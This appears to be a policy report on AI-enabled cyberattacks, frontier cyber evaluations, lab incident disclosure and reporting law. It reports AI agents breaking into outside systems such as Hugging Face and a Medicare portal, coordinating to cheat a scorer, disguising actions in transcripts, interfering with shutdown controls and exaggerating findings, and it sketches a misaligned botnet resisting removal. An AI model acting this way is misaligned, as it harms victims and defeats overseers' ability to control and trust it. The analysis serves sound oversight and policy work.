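AISI also estimates how quickly this ability grows, by measuring the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone. It first found that the length doubled every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

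The trend will become harder to measure, because once a model solves the hardest range in every run, AISI can't tell from that range how much more the model can do. The institute plans a version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI grades the cyber risk of its models as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, SiliconANGLE reported. It later made Astra the first model to get that rating.

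According to OODA Loop, a model reaches the Critical level if it can independently develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI wrote this capability threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it. The company had some reason to be cautious about announcing it, since the rating obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, but "critical hacking abilities" is also a form of advertising. Outside results are therefore useful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. (Both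 did better on Hard than on Medium, so the grades are a rough guide at best to what a model finds difficult.)

Irregular's results are evidence of a large jump between the two models. They also suggest that "many hardened systems" should not be read as all of them, so Astra may deserve the rating and still fail against the best-protected targets.

### Attacks that investigators have seen

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Some security researchers doubted the account, mainly because the company published no technical traces that other defenders could check against their own records. Anthropic also said that Claude had exaggerated its findings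 and at times claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Anthropic returned to the subject in a September 2026 threat report, which Amodei links to in his essay. According to ITWeb, the company now says that AI is becoming more autonomous in attacks, with groups of agents carrying out intrusions from scouting to data theft. In one Russian espionage operation, agents rebuilt their malicious software whenever security products detected it. If that is accurate, it is an early case of persistence, in the sense of continuing after discovery.

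These reports show that serious attackers use AI, but they can't show how common this is, because a lab sees only what people do with its own models and not what they do with a rival's or with an open-weight model on their own hardware.

The NCSC has a wider view because victims across the British economy report to it. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had seen far more flaws being found but no corresponding rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

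The two statements are compatible if attackers who used to work by hand have switched to AI, since AI-assisted attacks would then rise while the total stayed much the same. They could also be compatible if most of the increase came in November. Burnham said that month saw more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, which implies a count more than six times the monthly average for May to October. But according to ITPro, he was counting attacks reported to the NCSC. The agency published advice on recognising such attacks on 24 November, and the news was full of them, so some victims probably reported attacks they would earlier have missed or not labelled as AI-assisted. Burnham also gave no absolute number, so the November count may still be small.

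Official totals give a baseline but don't yet test the forecast. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. It had to help with 337 of them, and 80 were nationally significant. The labs published their letter four days before that year ended. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives an official count of attacks linked to foreign states between January and May. Neither count separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

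Security companies publish figures on observed attacks, but they also sell protection against them. CrowdStrike, which signed the letter, found 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in 2024, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. If CrowdStrike is right, such attacks had already nearly doubled in a year, so "far more widespread" should mean even faster growth.

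Another company, Infrawatch, counted tools, not attacks, and found 8,105 computers running software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Security testers built these programs for legitimate work, and some of the computers presumably belong to testers rather than attackers.

Artex, the best known of the tools, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it. So the rise probably extends beyond Britain, although the only official comparison over time is British.

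The letter's signatories also predicted more *sophisticated* attacks, but evidence from observed attacks suggests otherwise. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities but made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The tools' activity is noisy and so fairly easy to detect, although the agency warns that later tools may be quieter. The NCSC also expects a more serious kind of attack, but later than the letter does. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

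Three months after the letter, its forecast of more widespread attacks looks right for Britain, based on thin official evidence. The AISI and Irregular tests support its forecast of more sophisticated attacks, but observed attacks so far provide little support. Timing was probably the easiest part to get right, since the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already said in June that the timeline for AI's effect on hacking was months, not years.

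According to Martin, the NCSC says organisations could prevent nearly every attack it has seen by following existing security advice. This supports the repair work and funding that the letter's signatories asked for. It gives much less support to limits on what labs may train, unless future attacks are of a different kind.

### Outages and mistaken blame

In mid-November 2026 a series of computer failures halted air travel in the United States, interrupted some of JPMorgan Chase's banking services and took down several Microsoft products, including email. On 17 November the country's top homeland security official said the recent outages had nothing to do with cyber-attacks and came from ageing systems in need of upgrades.

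The next day two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, wrote to the White House that AI-enabled threats were outpacing the country's defences. Their list of incidents included "rogue AI disrupting banking services", which anyone who had just read about JPMorgan could easily have connected to that news. Engadget noted in December that people watching the recent hacks and outages might wonder whether AI attacks, or even rogue AI, were the common cause.

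Such mistakes are easy to make because a failed server and a hacked one look the same to a customer. Finding the cause can take weeks, and in the meantime people assume whatever explanation is already in the news. Organisations have some reason to encourage this, since an attack by advanced AI is less embarrassing than poor maintenance.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced only a "disruption" on 27 November and later confirmed that it was an attack. Regular benefit and pension payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that customer data was lost. Burnham blamed AI tools, but the government has not named the tools or methods, and IBTimes UK cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Until the investigators report, the case remains a suspected AI-enabled attack.

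A law that requires companies to report serious incidents could reduce this confusion, but only if it also required them to correct those reports once the cause was known. Otherwise, first guesses that turned out to be wrong would stay in the statistics.

### Flaws in PHP and in encryption

Twice in late 2026, AI found weaknesses in technology that much of the internet shares. The first time, it found flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Researchers disclosed critical ones in October, and government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline. Owners may take sites offline as a precaution while they wait for a repair, so the number of offline sites is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

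Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These fixes protect organisations that install them promptly, but may increase the risk for others, because attackers can learn of a flaw when its fix is published. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

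The letter's signatories were optimistic about the contest between attackers and defenders, and wrote of a "defenders' window". Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, is less optimistic and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The second discovery concerned encryption, the scrambling that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use. The agency called the threat significant. But according to Arab News, the NSA and two other US offices said in a second statement that recent advances in AI do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to such systems.

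A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for solving mathematical problems on which encryption depends, but that nobody could yet use it in a practical attack. The NSA did not describe the discoveries reported to it. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "something" but couldn't give all the details yet. Independent mathematicians have therefore had little chance to check the claim.

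The NSA is concerned partly because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A method that works in 2030 could therefore expose messages sent in 2026. The British government said there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption and that nobody's data had been compromised. Britain and the United States aim to move to stronger encryption by the start of 2031.

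Neither discovery is evidence that attacks have increased. Both are more relevant to Amodei's forecast, because a program that spreads across the internet works best when many machines have the same flaw.

### The forecast of an internet-wide botnet

Amodei extrapolated his forecast from the agents that broke into Hugging Face but caused little economic damage. He imagined a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable, and based his timeframe of six to twelve months on the accelerating rate of AI progress. If the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete alone doubles every five months, those tasks would be 2.3 times as long after six months.

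Besides handling longer tasks, the agents in such a botnet would have to break into a huge variety of systems, keep access while owners tried to remove them, and do all this without being asked. There is evidence for each requirement, but it is uneven.

The evidence best supports the warnings about the models' skill. Since Amodei wrote, two models have taken over a fairly well-protected network on every attempt, without human help. But each run involved one small network disconnected from the internet, and typically took most of a day or longer. AISI did not test whether a model could spread from one organisation to another. It also did not test whether a model could keep control, because the exercise ended once the model controlled the research systems.

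Persistence is also doubtful because a frontier model needs powerful hardware, and the hijacked laptops and routers that make up an ordinary botnet could not run one. The agents could leave simple programs on those machines, but would themselves probably depend on a limited number of data centres, which their operators could shut down. A swarm would have to copy itself to other suitable hardware or do its damage before anyone reacted.

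As for motive, the Hugging Face agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including intrusions, interference with shutdown controls, deleted files and unauthorised payments. These incidents show that agents overstep their instructions, but they are far less serious than a coordinated seizure of the internet.

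Other informed people are worried but expect less damage, or expect it later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that the recent incidents were warning shots and that present systems could not yet cause damage on the scale that may become possible. He thought major incidents could come as early as 2027, which overlaps with the period in Amodei's forecast, but Rai does not report him predicting anything as large as the loss of the internet.

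Rai also describes a survey of 272 AI experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, published in July. Even with practical countermeasures, the experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyber-attacks would cause a catastrophe within five years at 12%, or about 2.5% a year if spread evenly. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so Amodei's botnet would qualify. The 12% is not an estimate for cyber-attacks alone. The survey came out before or soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the experts might give a higher number today. They were also estimating how likely a disaster is, while Amodei was writing about what a swarm could do.

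On present evidence, it is possible that AI agents will run a seriously damaging botnet within his period, and the December tests make this more plausible than it was when he wrote. Neither the tests nor the incidents come close to supporting the much stronger claim about "the entire internet". A government can think the risk justifies a law without accepting that claim, since a botnet that disabled one country's hospitals would be bad enough.

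### Who would have the capability

Rules for frontier labs could cover the swarm that Amodei fears, because it would belong to a lab or one of its testers. Most people behind AI-enabled attacks are outside the labs, so whether the rules would affect them depends on how they get their models.

The NCSC names two sources, "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A lab can look for resellers among its customers and cut them off, and a law could require it to do so. But the lab cannot cut off access to an open-weight model that another developer has released.

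According to Help Net Security, Haigh said AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months on cyber ability, and he expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Anyone with suitable hardware would then have access to a model of this strength, without enforceable safeguards, around the period Amodei described. The lag is an average over past releases, and it could lengthen if open-weight developers ran short of computing power or withheld their strongest models.

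Governments can check the gap between open and closed models by giving both the same test. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with other models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test that measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into a working attack.

If the lag holds, a rule that only controls who may use the leading labs' models gives defenders roughly four to six months. That helps organisations that can repair their systems in that time. Many hospitals and water utilities can't, so the rule would also need to cover open-weight releases to protect them.

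Theft could eliminate the lag. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that state-sponsored hackers, from China and elsewhere, posed a serious risk to the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed the leading labs at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND designed level 3 to withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and levels 4 and 5 to withstand operations by capable states. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions, according to Daily Sabah.

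If the report is right, a foreign intelligence service might obtain a frontier model before the public does and be able to remove any safeguards. A legal duty to protect model weights would address this risk, which rules on release or customer screening would not. Amodei has asked for such a duty in the United States. It would have to require more than level 3 and apply as soon as a lab finishes training a model, because a thief could take the model before its release.

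## What the labs' incident reports show about self-reporting

Most of what outsiders know about unauthorised agent actions comes from the companies whose agents carried them out. The labs run the tests, keep the logs and decide what to publish. Their 2026 disclosures can therefore establish that something happened, and sometimes why, but not how often it happens. When OpenAI published six further incidents on 16 September, it said they were neither evidence of how often such incidents happen nor a full list, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

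Case reports are better evidence about self-reporting because their dates show how long a company took to notice an incident, how long it then waited to disclose it, and whether someone else disclosed it first.

### Who spoke first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The public learned of it in September from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

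Anthropic announced its three intrusions on 30 July, after staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. The tests dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. Google did not confirm an incident from a May test until September, after a press report.

Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. According to Global News, Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI's explanation was that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

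| Incident | Event | Company knew | Victim or government heard from the company | Public heard | Who spoke first | Days from event to victim | Days from event to public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, and from OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face | 9 | 5, and 10 from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australian prime minister | 84 | 97 |
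| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | — | — | Early September | Press | — | Months |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July | — | 30 July | Anthropic | — | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Meta | — | — | — | 5 August | Meta | — | Months |
| Google | May | — | — | September | Press | — | 93 to 152 |

Dashes mark unconfirmed dates, and ranges are used where only the month of an event is known. The Hugging Face delays are counted from 11 July, when the agents entered the company's production systems.

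In two of the six cases, the company was the first to disclose the incident. Anthropic's case best supports voluntary disclosure, since its staff searched for incidents and published what they found within the month. OpenAI was in trouble over Hugging Face at the time, which may have prompted the search. But voluntary reporting was slow across the industry. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI as reporting incidents months after they happened.

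The table is also unavoidably biased because it contains only incidents that somebody eventually made public. Company disclosures left out some incidents, including the wiki and Google cases and an intrusion at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. OpenAI acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after outsiders had reported it. Nobody can tell from these cases how many others remain unknown.

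### Where the 97 days went in the Medicare case

The Medicare delay is the best documented, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the messages day by day. The announcement came 97 days after the intrusion, and the delay had a different cause in each of three periods.

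The agent read internal program files and left a small test file on the server. The government's systems did not detect this, and apparently nobody knew about it for the first 55 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called billions of training and evaluation runs.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's reason, which was that it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The notice, when it came, was an email to a public inbox for security tips. (The usual figure of 84 days from intrusion to notice mixes two time zones. On Australian clocks it was about 83.)

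The government accounted for the last 13 days of the delay. Staff read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Officials had rated the incident "low" in impact, and the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. A victim may therefore also want to keep an incident quiet, at least for a while, so a rule requiring a lab to tell only the victim would not guarantee that the public found out.

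Albanese criticised the late notice when he announced the intrusion in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed it. OpenAI discovered the intrusion by reviewing its logs, and without that review Australia might still not know about it. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

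### What OpenAI missed before Hugging Face

At Hugging Face the order was reversed, with the victim noticing first. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a dated account of what its own staff had seen by then, and it doesn't flatter the company:

- **26 May:** Around this date an internal team observes an agent reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal server during a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advise that the run does not have to stop.
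- **5 July:** Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of the server. They take it offline and rebuild it.
- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resume.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, having read Hugging Face's announcement, contacts the company as a customer to ask whether its own data is affected.
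- **19 July:** A new alert points to suspicious activity inside OpenAI.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and tells the company.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no outsider has tested this claim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical, describing a failure to act on several warnings.

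The candour of the August report is valuable because no outsider could have reconstructed the alert of 27 June or the decision to let the run continue. But OpenAI published these facts only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. The incidents in May and June were near misses, and under voluntary reporting a near miss remains undisclosed unless somebody at the company decides to disclose it.

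A company's first account of an incident also deserves some caution. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had stopped that intrusion six days before OpenAI's alert.

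OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company will publish those ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Its earlier disclosures took longer. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 9 August, 9 July and 25 May for incidents in the September batch, which were therefore disclosed 38, 69 and 114 days after discovery.

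The new deadlines are weakest for the most serious incidents. The framework allows more time for complex incidents, particularly those involving third parties, as any intrusion into someone else's system does. It would therefore have set no firm deadline for reporting the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents. OpenAI also didn't mention Medicare in the batch of 16 September, though it had emailed the Australian agency six days earlier.

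### How far outsiders could check the accounts

Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account of what happened on Hugging Face's side because it had its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and says the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face analysed the logs with an open-weight model because safeguards on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work. It later reconstructed the intrusion and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the hacking evaluations (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

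The two companies agree on the main dates but differ by several hours on when the agents gained full control of an outside machine on 9 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction puts it at 04:01 UTC, according to Dubach, and OpenAI's chronology confirms it only from 11:34. They may be describing different machines, and the difference matters little. Hugging Face could not work out who had attacked it or why, and in July it did not even know which model was involved.

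METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of them, investigated the agents' motives. OpenAI gave their investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of 700 with earlier talk of one or two agents.

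In an outside review of a single week, investigators improved on OpenAI's first account of both the scale of the incident and its cause. OpenAI had said in July that the models were intent on finding solutions to the test. But the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, and mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed this motive.

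However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited that review to the period from 7 to 13 July. This excludes the 27 June decision to let the run continue. Greenblatt adds that the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of those matters.

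Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the report's opening as reproduced by beSpacific (2026). They could not query the internal model behind most of the activity. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the LessWrong forum objected that OpenAI could redact the report and could refuse access next time. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and they took no payment for the work.

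Those readers also noticed that the team had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a model from the same family took a small part in the attack. In one case the AI reviewing the transcripts failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the human investigators had to correct it. Any outside body that takes on this work will also have a large volume of transcripts to read. One reader cited METR's estimate that the Hugging Face review used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI paid for. A regulator would need a budget for this or would depend on the company under investigation.

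The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids the problem of access by running models itself and keeping the records. In September it reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI knows how many runs had no incident, so it can calculate a rate, which incident reports can't supply. That rate applies only to AISI's simulation and is weak evidence of how often agents do such things in a lab's everyday training.

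Investigators with legal powers could fill other gaps. On 30 September, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into the labs, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). California is also investigating. Such agencies can usually demand documents that a company would not volunteer, but they start investigating only after an incident and may never publish most of what they collect.

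### What reporting laws would have required

Four sets of rules have deadlines to compare these delays with. The rules differ in who must report and in what counts as an incident, and the definition of an incident matters more than the length of the deadline.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it injures or kills someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars of damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to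 get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Its final text follows California's closely, but it takes effect only in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

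Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require an organisation whose systems have been attacked to notify its regulator within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72 hours. The duty covers operators of essential services, data centres and certain digital and IT suppliers. In these cases, it would have applied to victims in those categories, if there were any, rather than to the labs.

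| Rule | Start of the clock | Hugging Face: report due | Medicare: report due | Would it have applied? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Lab discovers the incident | 4 August | 27 August | Hugging Face arguable, Medicare probably not |
| RAISE Act | Lab learns of the incident | 23 July | 15 August | Not yet in force, with the same doubts about definition |
| EU code of practice | Lab learns its model was involved | 25 July | 17 August | Doubtful for both |
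| UK bill | Victim becomes aware | 14 July, in full by 16 July | 16 September, in full by 18 September | Only for a regulated victim in Britain |

In the Hugging Face case, the question under California's law is whether the agents used deception against OpenAI's controls. The outside investigators found that agents disguised their actions in their own transcripts, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely to mislead people. A lawyer could argue either side, and the company makes the first judgement. The date from which the reporting deadline runs is just as open to argument. If "discovery" meant 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the internal server, the report would have been due on 20 July. If it meant the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

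European rules are hard to apply here because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that carried out most of the activity at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. The agent in the Medicare portal was also internal, and that breach was probably not "serious" as the code defines it.

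The same definitions would have been an obstacle in the other labs' cases, since no injuries have been reported in any of them. California's deadline could have brought Anthropic's announcement forward by at most two weeks, because the company found and disclosed the intrusions in the same month. If Google staff understood in May what had happened, the deadline would have made a much larger difference there, since a report would have been due by mid-June.

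None of the four rules would have led to the Australian government being told of the intrusion. Reports under California's rule go to a Californian office, those under New York's go to New York, and those under the code go to the European Commission's AI Office. The British bill deals with British regulators. An American lab that breaks into an Australian government server owes Australia only what Australian law can compel it to give. The Australian government is now considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Of the gaps in these cases, this one most clearly needs an agreement between countries. A modest agreement would require a state whose lab discovers such an intrusion to ensure that the affected state is told within days.

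A deadline that runs from discovery also does not shorten the longest part of the Medicare delay, the time before the intrusion was discovered. With a five-day limit, the government would have heard on 17 August, 24 days sooner than it did but still 60 days after the intrusion. To shorten the rest, a law would have to make labs search their logs promptly. Without such a duty, a reporting deadline gives companies a slight incentive not to search.

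### Protected reporting under a legal duty

The argument for leaving disclosure to the labs is that they control the evidence. Only OpenAI could have searched its training runs for the Medicare intrusion, and only Anthropic could have reviewed its own tests. If each discovery leads to prosecutions and lawsuits, a company's lawyers will advise it to search less and write less down. The threat of legal action is real. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, though its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

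OpenAI came forward despite that complaint, within a day of making the connection. But its involvement could hardly have stayed hidden, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of OpenAI's servers. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a lab would do if no one else had a record of the incident.

Aviation eases the fear of punishment for reporting mistakes while still requiring airlines to disclose accidents. In the United States, pilots and other staff can report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If they report within ten days, the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations, though not for crimes or accidents. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board can examine the aircraft and its records. Litigants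 may not use the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

Applied to AI, the confidential channel would take reports of events like those of 26 May and 27 June, in which agents overstepped inside a lab and harmed nobody outside it. The legal duty would begin when an agent entered somebody else's system, even if it took nothing. It would require quick notice to the victim and to an authority, with corrections later. The authority would choose the period and questions for any investigation, as OpenAI did for the one by METR and Redwood. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR proposal that would do part of this. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation.

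The comparison with aviation has weak points. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier labs, so a report with the names removed might still identify the company. Pilots also have a reason to report their mistakes first, because air traffic controllers and radar can reveal them. A near miss inside a lab usually has no outside witness. Protection might therefore do more for individual employees than for companies. With it, the person on call who let the 27 June run continue could tell an outside body what happened without risking their career. Under OpenAI's current framework, that report goes to the company's own safety and alignment leaders, who decide what to do with it.

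## How far voluntary commitments have been kept

Besides reporting incidents, labs have pledged since 2023 to test models before release, protect model weights, stop work when safeguards fall short, and give outside evaluators access. Few labs have openly broken these promises. More often, labs have rewritten them or kept them in a reduced form.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

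1. Test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report security flaws.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish what each model can and cannot do.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
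8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first seven signatories limited these promises to models more powerful than any already released and intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments, which are formally still in effect. The White House never set up a way to monitor them.

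The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body could enforce them.

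The signatories included Mistral, a French lab, and Zhipu, a Chinese lab now called Z.ai. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai had no published framework and advised Mistral to publish a full one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks and updated them, but the institute says these frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

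It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. This is its most serious finding, because willingness to stop was the core of the Seoul promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

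### What the audits measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of those commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses.

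OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

The 16 companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. They earned 8 of a possible 48 points across three indicators, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8.

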